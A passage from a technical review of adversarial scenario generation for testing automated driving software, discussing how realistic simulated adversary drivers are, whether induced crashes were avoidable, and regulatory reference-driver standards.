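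A high F1 score shows that a style is recognisable, but a caricature of an aggressive driver would be recognisable too. The labels are uncertain, because it is hard to tell from a trajectory whether a driver was tired or just slow. Li and colleagues matched three simulated accidents to reports of real ones, including a collision after an aggressive driver cut in. These matches are evidence that such accidents happen, but three selected cases can't show that most of HDSim's accidents are realistic.

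HDSim may also attribute some behaviour to the wrong cause. An aggressive driver may see how small a gap is and take it anyway. That driver has a different goal, not a false belief, and might refuse to back off when the tested car comes closer than expected.

### Whether a destination is enough

Self-play is a more direct test of whether goals alone produce human driving. Every road user runs a copy of the same policy, and the copies learn together while each tries to reach its own destination. Unlike an adversary, no copy gains anything from causing another road user to crash.

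Gigaflow's vehicles drove 1.6 billion kilometres in this way, without any recordings of human drivers. They learned to merge in turn, get through crowded roundabouts and turn round when an accident blocked the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report a realism score of 0.62 in the Sim Agents Challenge, higher than the scores of several simulators that learned from human recordings.

But Gigaflow rewarded vehicles for much more than reaching a destination. It also encouraged them to stay in the centre of their lanes, and penalised collisions, harsh acceleration, and running red lights or stop signs. The weights varied between vehicles, so some drove cautiously while a few would drive against the traffic. Much of the resemblance to human drivers may therefore come from traffic rules that the researchers wrote into the reward.

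The vehicles also lacked human fallibility. With settings that put safety first, they averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, 2026) reports about 680,000 kilometres between infractions for an open-source counterpart, along with results close to the state of the art on standard driving benchmarks. These results show impressive competence, but competent driving is not necessarily humanlike.

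Cornelisse and Vinitsky explain that a self-play vehicle whose only goal is to arrive has no reason to prefer one side of the road, as long as the others choose the same side. It can also pass closer to other vehicles than human comfort and reaction times would allow, because they are copies of itself.

To measure the effect, Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained vehicles with a reward only for reaching a destination. In new scenes, these vehicles had a collision rate of 8.9% among copies of themselves, but 27.3% among replayed human drivers. Adding a small penalty for departing from a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate among replayed drivers to 14.7%. Replayed drivers can't move out of the way, which probably raises both rates among them, but this limitation applied to the tests of both kinds of vehicle.

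Later experiments in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* also found that vehicles trained without human data finished their short trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for those trained with it. A self-play vehicle learns to hurry because training discounts later rewards, whereas most people are content to arrive on time. Vehicles trained without human data also squeezed through narrow gaps, and 23.3% of the collisions they caused involved a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for the others.

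Self-play vehicles trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, showed similar problems. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on others to cooperate. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main challenges in using self-play on real roads.

A destination is therefore not enough to make a vehicle's behaviour natural, because people also share conventions about where to drive and who goes first, and expect others to follow them. Vehicles trained by self-play learn what to expect from copies of themselves, so they may not learn these conventions. Human recordings can supply them, but *TerraZero* (2026) objects that this keeps vehicles from exploring beyond recorded behaviour. The objection matters more for adversaries than for background vehicles,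 because the recordings contain few conflicts.

### Drivers who mean harm

A brake-checker gets in front of another car and brakes hard, usually to punish or frighten the driver behind. A fraudster who stages crashes may do the same to be hit and claim on the insurance. Both have reasons that are easy to understand, and both need only a mirror and a brake pedal. But Wachi's measure would count the fraudster's collision as a failure, and a prior fitted to ordinary driving would give such braking a very low probability.

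So an adversary isn't unnatural just because it tries to make the tested car crash. But by the same reasoning, ramming is natural too, since an enraged driver can ram another car on purpose without special knowledge or reflexes. A developer who wants to exclude ramming needs another criterion, such as how rare the motive is or whether the tested car could have escaped.

A hostile driver's motive still limits what he would do. A fraudster wants to collect the money, so he would be unlikely to stage the crash at motorway speed in front of a heavy lorry. An adversary that did so would need a different explanation.

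### Knowledge no driver could have

An adversary can also move like an ordinary driver while using information that no driver has. Suppose it can read the tested car's planned path from the simulator. The tested car is due to move left in two seconds but hasn't signalled or begun to turn. The adversary, already in the left lane, gently speeds up and closes the gap. It has a destination, its acceleration is ordinary and it doesn't need fast reflexes, so only a check on the information it used would find anything wrong.

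A driver might speed up at that moment by coincidence, so one episode isn't enough evidence. Testers can run many encounters in which the tested car looks the same until it moves, but plans to go left in half of them and stay in its lane in the rest. A driver who had to guess would be right about half the time, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰).

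Removing the plan from the adversary's inputs may not be enough, because the adversary also acquires knowledge during training. After many thousands of episodes against the same software, it may have learned exactly how small a gap makes the tested car hesitate. People who drive near automated taxis might learn some of the ways the taxis behave, but they don't have thousands of collisions to learn from. Self-play vehicles that pass too close to one another have a similar advantage, since they have learned exactly how their copies respond.

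Testers can reduce this advantage by training the adversary against several other driving programs and using the tested software only at the end. Feng and colleagues did something similar in 2021 when they used standard driver models to estimate the chance of a crash. However, the adversary may then miss faults that only the tested software has.

A failure found using hidden knowledge can still be useful. Wang and colleagues' search also used the outcomes of earlier runs to choose when a pedestrian appeared, but the pedestrian reacted only to what it perceived. Such an unlucky coincidence can happen on a real road, and a fault it exposes is worth repairing. A crash that requires ten correct guesses in a row is much less relevant.

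### Inventing a motive

The main objection to this definition is that someone can invent a motive for almost any trajectory. A car that circles in the road at top speed might belong to a stunt driver, or to someone trying to impress friends. More generally, we can define a reward that gives 1 for every step along a trajectory and 0 for any other step. A perfectly rational driver with that goal would follow the trajectory exactly. If any goal is allowed, the definition excludes only behaviour that human limits make impossible.

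The best reply is to fix the possible motives before looking at the adversary's behaviour, and to ask how common each one is. The probability of a trajectory T is then

p(T) = the sum over all m of p(m) × p(T | m)

where m is one combination of goal, belief and human limits. Suppose that one driver in 10,000 wants to brake-check the car behind, and that such a driver brakes hard in half of all encounters. This motive contributes 0.0001 × 0.5, or 1 in 20,000, to the probability of hard braking. Now suppose that another driver in 10,000 wants to follow some arbitrary path exactly, and that there are a million equally likely paths. The motive for any particular path then contributes only 1 in 10 billion, even though it explains that path perfectly.

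A real motive should also predict what the driver does when circumstances change. A fraudster who brakes to cause a rear-end collision has no reason to do so when nobody is behind, and a driver in a hurry should stay in a hurry after passing the tested car. Testers can change the circumstances and check whether the adversary's behaviour still fits the motive. A motive invented to explain one trajectory is unlikely to explain the behaviour across several changes.

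In both COMMOTIONS and HDSim, the researchers follow part of this advice by choosing an individual or a driving style before the encounter begins. COMMOTIONS has the firmer basis because its developers compared it with human behaviour, whereas HDSim uses a language model to generate what a drunk driver would perceive. Neither experiment estimates how common its dangerous individuals or styles are on real roads.

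The reply therefore makes the definition depend on probability again, this time the probability of motives as well as movements. It works only if researchers know roughly how many drivers are drunk, angry or hoping for an insurance payment. Traffic recordings are a poor source for this because they show what drivers did but seldom why.

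## Whether the tested car could have avoided the failure

Whether the tested car could have avoided the failure is a separate question from naturalness. For a developer who wants a list of faults to repair, it matters more than naturalness, since they may not need to know how many drivers are drunk or angry.

Drivers sometimes enter a motorway in the wrong direction. Suppose one comes over a crest 100 metres ahead at night, and both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If the tested car takes 1.15 seconds to respond, only 31 metres remain between them, which they will close in about half a second. In that time, swerving at the limit of its tyres would move the tested car about 1.3 metres sideways, less than the width of a car. The situation is natural, but a crash would be weak evidence about the quality of the software.

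Suppose the simulator places a concrete block on an empty, straight road, 200 metres ahead of the tested car. The situation is contrived because nobody would leave a block there. But the car can stop in about 94 metres, given the same delay and braking at 7.6 metres per second squared. If it hits the block, it has a fault in how it detects or responds to stationary objects, which its developers can repair.

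### How much room the tested car needs

For a cut-in, the calculation uses the closing speed v, meaning how much faster the tested car is than the car in front. If the front car holds its speed, the tested car needs a gap of

d = vρ + v² / 2b

where ρ is its response delay and b is how hard it brakes. With a closing speed of 8 metres per second, a delay of 1.15 seconds and braking at 7.6 metres per second squared, the delay uses up 9.2 metres and the braking another 4.2, or about 13.4 in total. A cut-in at 20 metres is therefore avoidable. One at 10 metres is not avoidable by braking alone, although the tested car might still swerve into an empty lane. If it only brakes, it hits the other car at a closing speed of 7.2 metres per second.

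The same formula gives the longest reaction delay at which the car could still avoid the collision. It is 1.97 seconds for the cut-in at 20 metres and 0.72 seconds for the one at 10 metres. This is more informative than a yes or no because it shows how quickly a driver would have to react.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which presents a method for generating collision scenarios with language models, uses a simpler rule. It samples moments in a window before each collision and counts the collision as avoidable if, at any of them, the tested car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or enough space ahead to stop. The stopping distance assumes braking at 6.5 metres per second squared and adds a margin of 1.5 metres, but leaves out the response delay. This omission makes the rule lenient, as does requiring only one moment with enough space. A sudden cut-in three metres ahead of the bumper could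 count as avoidable if the window begins earlier, when the lane was still clear.

By this rule, 39.8% of the collisions were avoidable when the CARLA simulator's built-in controller drove the tested car, and 84.1% when a learned driving program did. The share therefore depends on the driving software as well as the adversary, so developers can use it to compare two adversaries only if both attacked the same software.

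### Searching for an escape after the crash

A more thorough approach is to search for a path that the tested car could have taken. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called STRIVE. In STRIVE, a neural network trained on recorded traffic turns a short list of numbers for each vehicle into a trajectory. Lists that are likely under the network produce ordinary driving.

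1. Starting from a real scene, STRIVE adjusts the numbers for all the other vehicles until one of them collides with the tested car. It penalises unlikely numbers.
2. It then keeps the other vehicles on those trajectories and searches for a path on which the tested car avoids the collision while still driving plausibly.
3. If the search fails, it discards the scene.

Rempe and colleagues nearly remove the penalty for unlikely driving from whichever vehicle is about to hit the tested car, because their recordings contained no collisions and a strong penalty made collisions hard to produce. The human-driving prior therefore constrains that vehicle least, even though its naturalness is most in doubt.

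STRIVE altered fewer than 500 promising scenes, chosen from 1,200 eight-second recordings. A rule-based driving program collided in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones. A search found a way for the car to avoid 86.8% of the collisions in the altered scenes, which makes about 24 avoidable collisions per 100 scenes. When the tested car instead replayed its recorded path, it collided in 43.7% of scenes, and the search found a way to avoid 82.4% of those collisions.

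Rempe and colleagues also built a simpler adversary that could accelerate and steer like a car but had no model of traffic. In scenes where both methods caused a collision, the search found a way for the tested car to avoid 83.5% of STRIVE's collisions and 73.4% of the simpler adversary's. So a model fitted to ordinary traffic may make failures more often avoidable as well as more natural.

The failures helped the researchers diagnose the driving program. Most of the head-on and rear collisions used for tuning happened whatever settings they gave it, which pointed to its inability to change lanes. Collisions from behind were also the type that the tested car most often had no way to avoid. Rempe and colleagues explain that a negligent driver behind is often at fault in these.

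A failed search doesn't prove that there was no escape, because the program may have missed one. A successful search can also mislead, because the program has access to the adversary's future movements. If a car in the next lane is going to cut in three metres ahead in two seconds, the program can slow the tested car now, before there is any sign of danger, which no driver could be expected to do.

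*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) removes part of this advantage by requiring the tested car to continue as it would have driven without the attack until a reaction delay has passed, before it can take another path. The search for that path still uses the attacker's future movements, so it could choose a swerve to the left because the attacker is about to move right. The paper therefore also checks whether a fixed braking response, which doesn't use this information, would have avoided the collision.

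The definition makes an exception for being struck from behind. If the tested car brakes so hard that the vehicle behind hits it, the original failure still counts as avoidable. This is reasonable if the following driver was too close, but it means an "escape" can include a different crash.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) describes a way to generate vehicles on a collision course, each paired with a swerve or braking manoeuvre that avoids the collision. Developers can then train driving software on these pairs.

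### Leaving the tested car a way out

Discarding unavoidable failures afterwards wastes the effort that went into generating them. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, instead train the adversary to leave the tested car an escape. For each state s of the traffic, they define

V(s) = the smallest value, over every way the tested car could drive, of the greatest danger it would meet from s onwards

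Chen and colleagues set the danger at −1 while the nearest vehicle is more than 0.1 metres away, and at 18 when it is closer. If V(s) is zero or less, some way of driving keeps the tested car safe. They call the set of all such states the largest feasible region. Because the region assumes the best possible driving, it can include states from which the tested software would crash.

Nobody can try every way of driving, so a neural network estimates V from 300,000 samples of simulated driving. The adversary earns reward for reaching a point on the tested car's route only if the tested car is inside the region where it can still avoid failure and stays there at the next step. Otherwise, training pushes the adversary to make failure avoidable again.

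Chen and colleagues tested this at junctions on two CARLA maps, Town05 and Town02. They compared FREA with an adversary without that limit and with one that received a fixed penalty whenever the tested car left the region. In episodes that ended in a collision, they also measured how far apart the cars were when the tested car first had no way to avoid one.

| Adversary | Collisions, Town05 | Distance when escape ran out | Collisions, Town02 | Distance when escape ran out |
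|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 37.5% | 10.57 m | 30.0% | 12.40 m |
| Fixed penalty | 11.25% | 9.13 m | 24.29% | 9.16 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 6.25 m | 5.71% | 4.94 m |

A shorter distance means that the tested car could still escape until later in the encounter. FREA does best on both maps, but the evidence for its distances is weak. The collision rates are consistent with 80 episodes in Town05 and 70 in Town02, which would mean that each of FREA's distances comes from only about four collisions. The network that estimated when the car could no longer escape had also guided FREA's training, so the adversary may partly have learned to score well on the network's estimates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated region from which the car can escape changes with the training settings, mainly because their data were limited.

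FREA's low collision rate could also hide some faults. The tested car may leave the region by braking too late. The adversary has learned to reduce the danger in that situation, so it may back off just before the fault causes a crash. The method can still distinguish between driving programs to some extent. When Chen and colleagues trained the adversary against one program and then tested that program and another in Town05, the first collided in 4% of runs and the second in 10%.

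An adversary can leave the tested car a way to avoid the failure and still drive unnaturally. One adversary reversed towards the tested car to try again after a failed attack. Another crossed a solid yellow line to reach the car, because it received no map and so had no information about the line. Few people drive like this, though the tested car may have had plenty of room in both cases.

Other designs deliberately limit the tested car's escape routes. In *KG-ASG* (2026), one adversary creates the main conflict while "support vehicles" block the escape routes without touching the tested car. Each vehicle might pass a check on its own driving even if the group had left the tested car no way out. Only a check on the remaining escape routes would detect this.

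### Comparing the tested car with another driver

If a second driver gets through the situation that defeated the tested car, the failure was avoidable. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, turn this idea into a reward. Their method, PAIRED, has an adversary that designs an environment and two agents that attempt the same task in it. The protagonist is the agent they want to train, and the antagonist is the one for comparison. The adversary's reward is the protagonist's regret:

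regret = the antagonist's total reward − the protagonist's total reward

In a driving test, the tested car would be the protagonist. Suppose each agent gets 1 for passing safely and 0 for crashing. In the merge at three metres, the crash is unavoidable, so both agents crash and the regret is 0. At 20 metres, a competent antagonist brakes in time, so the regret is 1 if the tested car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The adversary therefore gains nothing from unavoidable crashes, and nobody has to define in advance which crashes are unavoidable.

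Dennis and colleagues tested the method on mazes and a simulated hopping robot, not on cars. After training with PAIRED, agents solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary that only tried to make them fail solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained in random environments solved neither. These figures measure what the agents learned, so they are indirect evidence that the training environments were solvable.

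The robot experiment is more direct. The adversary pushed on the robot's joints with limited strength for the first 300 rounds of training. When the limit was lifted, the purely hostile adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED's adversary left the task achievable.

Regret misses an avoidable failure if the antagonist also fails to find the escape, so the adversary gets no reward for exposing a fault that developers could repair. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average, but this can produce positive regret even when the antagonist drives no better. Suppose two equally good drivers each survive a situation half the time. At least one of the antagonist's four attempts will succeed 94% of the time, while the protagonist averages 0.5, so the expected regret is 0.44.

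*Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving* (2024) applies regret to traffic without training an antagonist. It compares the driver's expected reward with the best result achieved in the scenario. This saves computing time, but if the driver has never avoided failure in a scenario, its best result is also poor, and the method may treat the driver's fault as an impossible task. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) replaces the antagonist with an expert driving program and counts a scenario as solvable if the expert completes its route without a collision.

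### Who was to blame

Corso and colleagues wanted adaptive stress testing to find failures that were the car's fault, so they based the reward on blame. They assigned blame using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driving rules from which they also took the safe-distance formula. Once a situation becomes dangerous, these rules require each road user to respond in certain ways, such as braking at or above a minimum rate. The program can therefore label the car's behaviour at every time step as proper or improper. A collision counts as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeds a threshold.

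They trained one adversary with the basic reward and one with the new reward, then sampled 1,000 action sequences from each. The basic reward led to the collisions mentioned earlier, in which the car was mostly blameless, including one where a pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point before every collision, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the time steps. One of these collisions was a more useful failure for developers, because sensor noise kept the car from stopping when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

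Corso and colleagues measured the improvement with the same rules that defined the reward, so it mainly shows that the search worked. The limits that the developer enters also affect which failures the search finds, as they warn. They set the response time to zero, for example, because their simulated car had no delay. As printed, their formula also penalizes episodes without a qualifying failure more heavily the more improperly the car behaved. This would steer the search away from the improper behavior they were looking for, so it may be a misprint.

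A separate experiment with two cars and two pedestrians rewarded the adversary for finding varied failures and did not use the driving rules. Under the basic reward, pedestrians had caused all 25 failures. With the reward for variety, pedestrians caused 15, while in four a car came too close to a pedestrian and in six one car followed another too closely. So an adversary may find useful failures simply because it can no longer repeat the easiest one.

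Whether a car is to blame for a crash is a separate question from whether it could have avoided it. A car that fails to brake for the three-metre merge breaks the rules, but it would have crashed even if it had braked. A car can also be blameless in a collision it could have prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes that giving way can be safer even for a car with the right of way.

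### The reference drivers that regulators use

Regulators need a similar distinction to decide which crashes a manufacturer must prevent. ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based testing of automated driving, uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Whether a collision is foreseeable depends on exposure, meaning how often such situations arise, and whether it is preventable depends on what a driver could have done. The falling ladder from the first section might be preventable but not foreseeable, and the three-metre merge foreseeable but not preventable.

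UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to define which collisions are preventable. The model driver takes time to notice a danger and respond, then brakes up to a set limit. The automated system should avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided.

A draft European Union rule from 2021 took the same approach for cut-ins. It required the system to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision was at least

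v / 2a + τ/2 + the reaction time

where v is again the closing speed, a is the deceleration and τ is the time the brakes take to build up. If the brakes act at once, the figures from the earlier example give 1.68 seconds, or 13.4 metres at 8 metres per second. If they take 0.6 seconds to build up, the distance rises to 15.8 metres.

The draft rule measured this time from the moment the other vehicle was more than 30 centimetres into the lane. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) calls this limit arbitrary, because a system could recognise a cut-in much earlier. In the example with a 10-metre gap, recognising the cut-in 0.43 seconds sooner would prevent the crash. The analysis also criticises the draft for overlooking cut-ins so close that only a sideways movement could help.

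Human drivers vary in how fast they respond, so preventability can also be a probability. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) simulates a skilled and attentive driver and treats a collision as preventable if that driver's chance of crashing is below one half. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, every cut-in with an initial gap above 20 metres is preventable, but at 50 metres per second a large range of cut-ins is not.

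In 10,000 simulated encounters of each kind, this driver crashed 24 times after a cut-in, nine times when the car ahead braked, and never when approaching a slower vehicle. So an attentive driver would prevent nearly all collisions in typical encounters, and the boundary matters mainly for the extreme encounters that adversaries produce. The threshold of one half is also a choice, and it means a collision counts as preventable even if the model driver would crash 40% of the time.

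Waymo compares its software with NIEON, a reference driver that is unimpaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), NIEON's response times come from a distribution fitted to those of human drivers who were looking at the road when the conflict arose. Waymo makes the test stricter or easier by choosing how fast NIEON responds, and it uses different settings for conflicts with vehicles and with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians.

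In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical rules in two votes, under agreements from 1958 and 1998. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and its manufacturer to support that claim with a documented safety case.

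UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a UN official quoted by The Korea Herald gave January 2027. According to UN News, manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, track tests and road trials. Before a simulation can apply the standard, someone has to turn "competent and careful" into numbers, such as a response time and a braking limit.

### How good the reference driver should be

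Which failures count as avoidable depends on the reaction delay assumed for the driver. In the cut-in at 10 metres, a driver with a delay of 1.15 seconds crashes, while one with a delay of 0.5 seconds stops with about 1.8 metres to spare. A regulator setting a minimum standard may reasonably use the slower driver. But a filter based on that driver would exclude a crash that a developer would want to know about if their software can respond in half a second.

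A perfect reference driver causes the opposite problem. If it reacted without delay and knew the adversary's plans, it could escape almost anything, and the developer would get a long list of failures that no real system could prevent. A search like STRIVE's can come close to being such a driver.

Instead of choosing one driver as the standard, developers could report the longest reaction time that would still have avoided each failure. They could deal first with failures that even a slow driver would have avoided, such as the cut-in at 20 metres, and later with those that required a response in under a second. This wouldn't settle how to count escapes by swerving, because whether a swerve is safe depends on the traffic in the next lane.

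### Caution before the danger appears

A reference driver who takes over when the danger appears starts with the tested car's speed and position. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 15 metres ahead of the tested car. At 50 km/h, the car travels 16 metres during the driver's 1.15-second delay, so it hits the child before it begins to brake. With the same delay, it would stop after 14.2 metres from 30 km/h, just short of the child.

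If the assessment begins when the child appears, the faster car's collision is unavoidable and the developer discards it. But a careful driver would have slowed down before passing the van. A car that drives too fast or follows too closely will often get into situations it can't escape, so this filter removes failures that its own driving caused. Software that drives less safely could then appear to have fewer faults.

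The driving rules that Corso and colleagues used have the same gap. They explain that the rules label an action improper only when a collision is already imminent. Waymo's comparison with NIEON covers only conflicts in which its car responds to someone else, so Waymo needs other tests to show whether the car approaches such conflicts carefully.

Starting the assessment earlier brings back the hindsight problem. If the tested car may change its driving before the child appears, a search that is given the child's path will always choose to slow down, even on a street with no parked van. The reference driver therefore has to drive the whole episode using only what it could see, so that any slowing reflects caution rather than foresight. The antagonist in PAIRED comes close to this because it starts from the same point as the protagonist and has to find its own way through the environment.

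The expert driver used for comparison should be required to complete its route, as in *From Attacks to Curricula*, because it could otherwise avoid collisions by staying parked. In a closed loop, the adversary will also respond to the expert's more careful driving, so the expert may face a different encounter from the one in which the tested car crashed.

### Crashes that the car can only make less severe

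Some crashes are unavoidable under any reasonable assumptions, but the tested car can still affect how serious they are. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* describes a simulated crash in which a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign. The Waymo car braked fully and slowed from 44 to 31 miles per hour before impact. This roughly halved its kinetic energy, which depends on the square of its speed. A developer who discarded the crash as unavoidable would lose the evidence that the braking had worked, or would fail to notice if a later version of the software no longer braked.

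In the cut-in at 10 metres, a quicker response can make the collision much less severe even when it comes too late to prevent it. The closing speed at impact is 8 metres per second if the tested car never brakes, 7.2 if it responds after 1.15 seconds, and about 3 if it responds after 0.8 seconds. A test that records only whether the cars touched does not distinguish these cases.

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests deal with this by measuring collisions and injury-causing collisions separately. Regret can also reflect severity if the reward falls as the impact speed rises. In a crash that neither driver could have avoided, the tested car's regret is then positive whenever the second driver would have hit at a lower speed. For example, if the tested car hits at 8 metres per second and the second driver would have hit at 3, the adversary is rewarded for exposing weak braking.

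## What happens to realism as adversaries are pushed harder

Developers can make most adversaries more dangerous by giving more weight to hitting the tested car. If they also require realistic behaviour, the adversary has fewer attacks to choose from, so its best attack will usually be weaker and can never be stronger. Hao and colleagues' highway adversary, for example, hit the tested car less often when they also rewarded it for driving naturally. The main practical questions are how much realism the adversary loses for each extra crash, and whether developers can learn anything from the extra crashes.

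Most of the methods that researchers have directly compared start from short scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. The adversary is usually one vehicle from the scene, and the method replaces that vehicle's recorded movement.

### How each method chooses its attack

CAT (closed-loop adversarial training, 2023) uses a network trained on recorded driving to predict where a vehicle might go next. The network proposes 32 trajectories for the adversary, and CAT selects one that would lead to a collision. The adversary then follows this trajectory whatever the tested car does.

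How CAT selects a trajectory affects how realistic its adversary is. Suppose the network gives a 90% probability to staying in lane, which never causes a collision, 9% to a cut-in that causes one 30% of the time, and 1% to a violent swerve that always does. If CAT multiplies each trajectory's probability by its chance of causing a collision, the cut-in scores 0.027 and the swerve 0.01, so CAT chooses the cut-in. If it considers only the chance of a collision, it chooses the swerve. *CtRL-Sim* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) describes CAT as looking for trajectories that are both probable and likely to cause a collision. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes it as taking the candidate most likely to collide, in which case the network only determines which trajectories are available. The paper also says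 that CAT can produce vehicles that spin on the spot.

Searching through more candidates makes this worse. If one candidate in 100 is a freak swerve, a set of 32 contains at least one about 28% of the time, and a set of 1,000 almost always does.

SEAL, which shares some researchers with the later RCG, selects from the same kind of candidate trajectories. It scores each one by how close it is likely to come to a collision and how far it is likely to push the tested car off its normal course. The chosen trajectory becomes a goal for a policy built from learned driving skills, so the adversary can still react on the way.

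RCG changes only how CAT or SEAL selects a candidate. Stoler and colleagues trained a network to map driving behaviours so that similar ones are close together and safe ones are apart from unsafe ones. They first trained it on ordinary traffic, then adjusted it using crash videos they had labelled. RCG keeps the six candidates that come closest to the tested car and picks the one nearest to known unsafe behaviour on the map. The stored examples of unsafe behaviour come from the ordinary recorded scenes, so the crash videos influence the choice only through the shape of the map.

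CtRL-Sim gives the tester a number to adjust. Its network learns to predict a driver's return, the total reward that the driver will collect from now on, and to choose actions that fit that return. There are separate returns for reaching a destination, staying clear of other vehicles and staying clear of the road edge. To make an agent worse or better at one of these, the tester "tilts" the predicted returns:

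tilted probability of return G ∝ p(G) × e^(κG)

A positive κ shifts probability towards high returns, and a negative κ shifts it towards low ones. Suppose the network gives a 1% probability to a future with a collision, and the collision lowers the return by one point. A κ of −5 increases the collision's relative weight by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to 60%. But no value of κ can produce a future to which the network gives zero probability.

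SAGE, the method that Nie and colleagues present, is also adjustable. They fine-tune two copies of a trajectory predictor, one with 90% of the weight on attacking and 10% on realism, and the other with the weights reversed. The tester then blends the networks' parameters:

θ = (1 − λ) × θ_realistic + λ × θ_adversarial

The tester can choose any λ between 0 and 1 without further training because both networks started as copies of the same network and still differ little from it. Without that similarity, blending two networks in this way would normally produce nonsense.

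Two details of SAGE's training conflict with what developers may want. The reward for a collision is 10 × (1 − t/T), where t is the time of the collision and T is the length of the episode. In an eight-second episode, a collision after two seconds earns 7.5 and one after six seconds earns 2.5. Nie and colleagues reward early collisions more because they are harder to avoid, but that also makes them less likely to reveal a fault developers can repair. SAGE also ranks any trajectory that crosses a solid line or leaves the road below every trajectory that does neither. This rules out driving through buildings, but it also discourages drifting across a solid centre line, as a drowsy driver might.

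The method in *Adv-BMT* starts with the crash. It samples a time, angle and speed for the collision, and a network that predicts traffic backwards in time generates the adversary's path to that point. A filter then removes adversaries that hardly move or turn too sharply. The limit on turning is 0.8 radians per metre, a turning radius of 1.25 metres. Ordinary cars need about 5 metres, so the filter allows turns that they can't make.

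### Turning up the pressure on one adversary

The clearest evidence of how pressure affects realism comes from testing a single method at several settings, because nothing else changes. Nie and colleagues ran SAGE and several other methods on about 370 scenes. One tested car replayed its recorded path, while another could react, using a policy trained in ordinary traffic. They first drove each car through the unmodified scene and gave its path to the adversary.

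| Adversary | Hit replayed car | Hit reacting car | Behaviour penalty | Crossed a solid line | Acceleration distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.94 | 18% | 1.56 |
| SEAL | 63.9% | 31.4% | 3.02 | 23% | 1.54 |
| SAGE, adversarial weight 0 | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 | 2% | 1.46 |
| SAGE, adversarial weight 0.5 | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 | 2% | 1.52 |
| SAGE, adversarial weight 1 | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 | 2% | 2.10 |

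The last three columns are for attacks on the replayed car. The behaviour penalty rises when a vehicle spins or turns through more than half a circle, and the acceleration distance is the Wasserstein distance from recorded driving. The share of scenes with a line crossing is the published average penalty divided by the 50-point penalty for each crossing, assuming at most one crossing per scene.

Against the replayed car, increasing the pressure by raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 triples the number of hits and raises the behaviour penalty by only 0.15. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 adds another 26 percentage points to the hit rate but triples the penalty.

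The gains that sacrificed little realism nearly disappear when the car can react. The first increase in adversarial pressure raises the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, or about nine scenes, and almost all of the improvement comes from the second increase, which sacrifices more realism. CAT's success rate also falls by two thirds against the reacting car. An adversary facing a replayed car knows its exact path, which no driver could, so its success against that car probably overstates how dangerous realistic driving can be.

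CtRL-Sim shows a similar trade-off. Rowe and colleagues ran it on 1,000 scenes with two interacting vehicles. The tested car was another CtRL-Sim agent, tilted towards good driving. They fine-tuned a second version of the adversary on 3,577 scenes generated by CAT, about 60% of which contained a collision.

| Adversary | Tilt (κ) | Hit tested car | Jensen–Shannon distance | Speed at collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
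| CAT | – | 61.4% | 0.187 | 6.9 m/s |
| CtRL-Sim | 10 | 8.7% | 0.103 | 8.3 m/s |
| CtRL-Sim | −10 | 10.0% | 0.108 | 7.4 m/s |
| CtRL-Sim, fine-tuned | 50 | 12.8% | 0.156 | 6.0 m/s |
| CtRL-Sim, fine-tuned | 10 | 18.5% | 0.126 | 6.1 m/s |
| CtRL-Sim, fine-tuned | −10 | 33.8% | 0.174 | 6.3 m/s |

Tilting alone had little effect on the original version, probably because its training data contained so few collisions. Fine-tuning made tilting much more effective but also moved the behaviour further from recorded driving. Some of that change is unavoidable in an adversary that creates conflicts.

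The fine-tuned adversary also becomes less realistic when the tilt rises from 10 to 50, even though it hits the tested car less often. Extremely careful driving differs from recorded driving too, so a less aggressive adversary isn't necessarily more natural.

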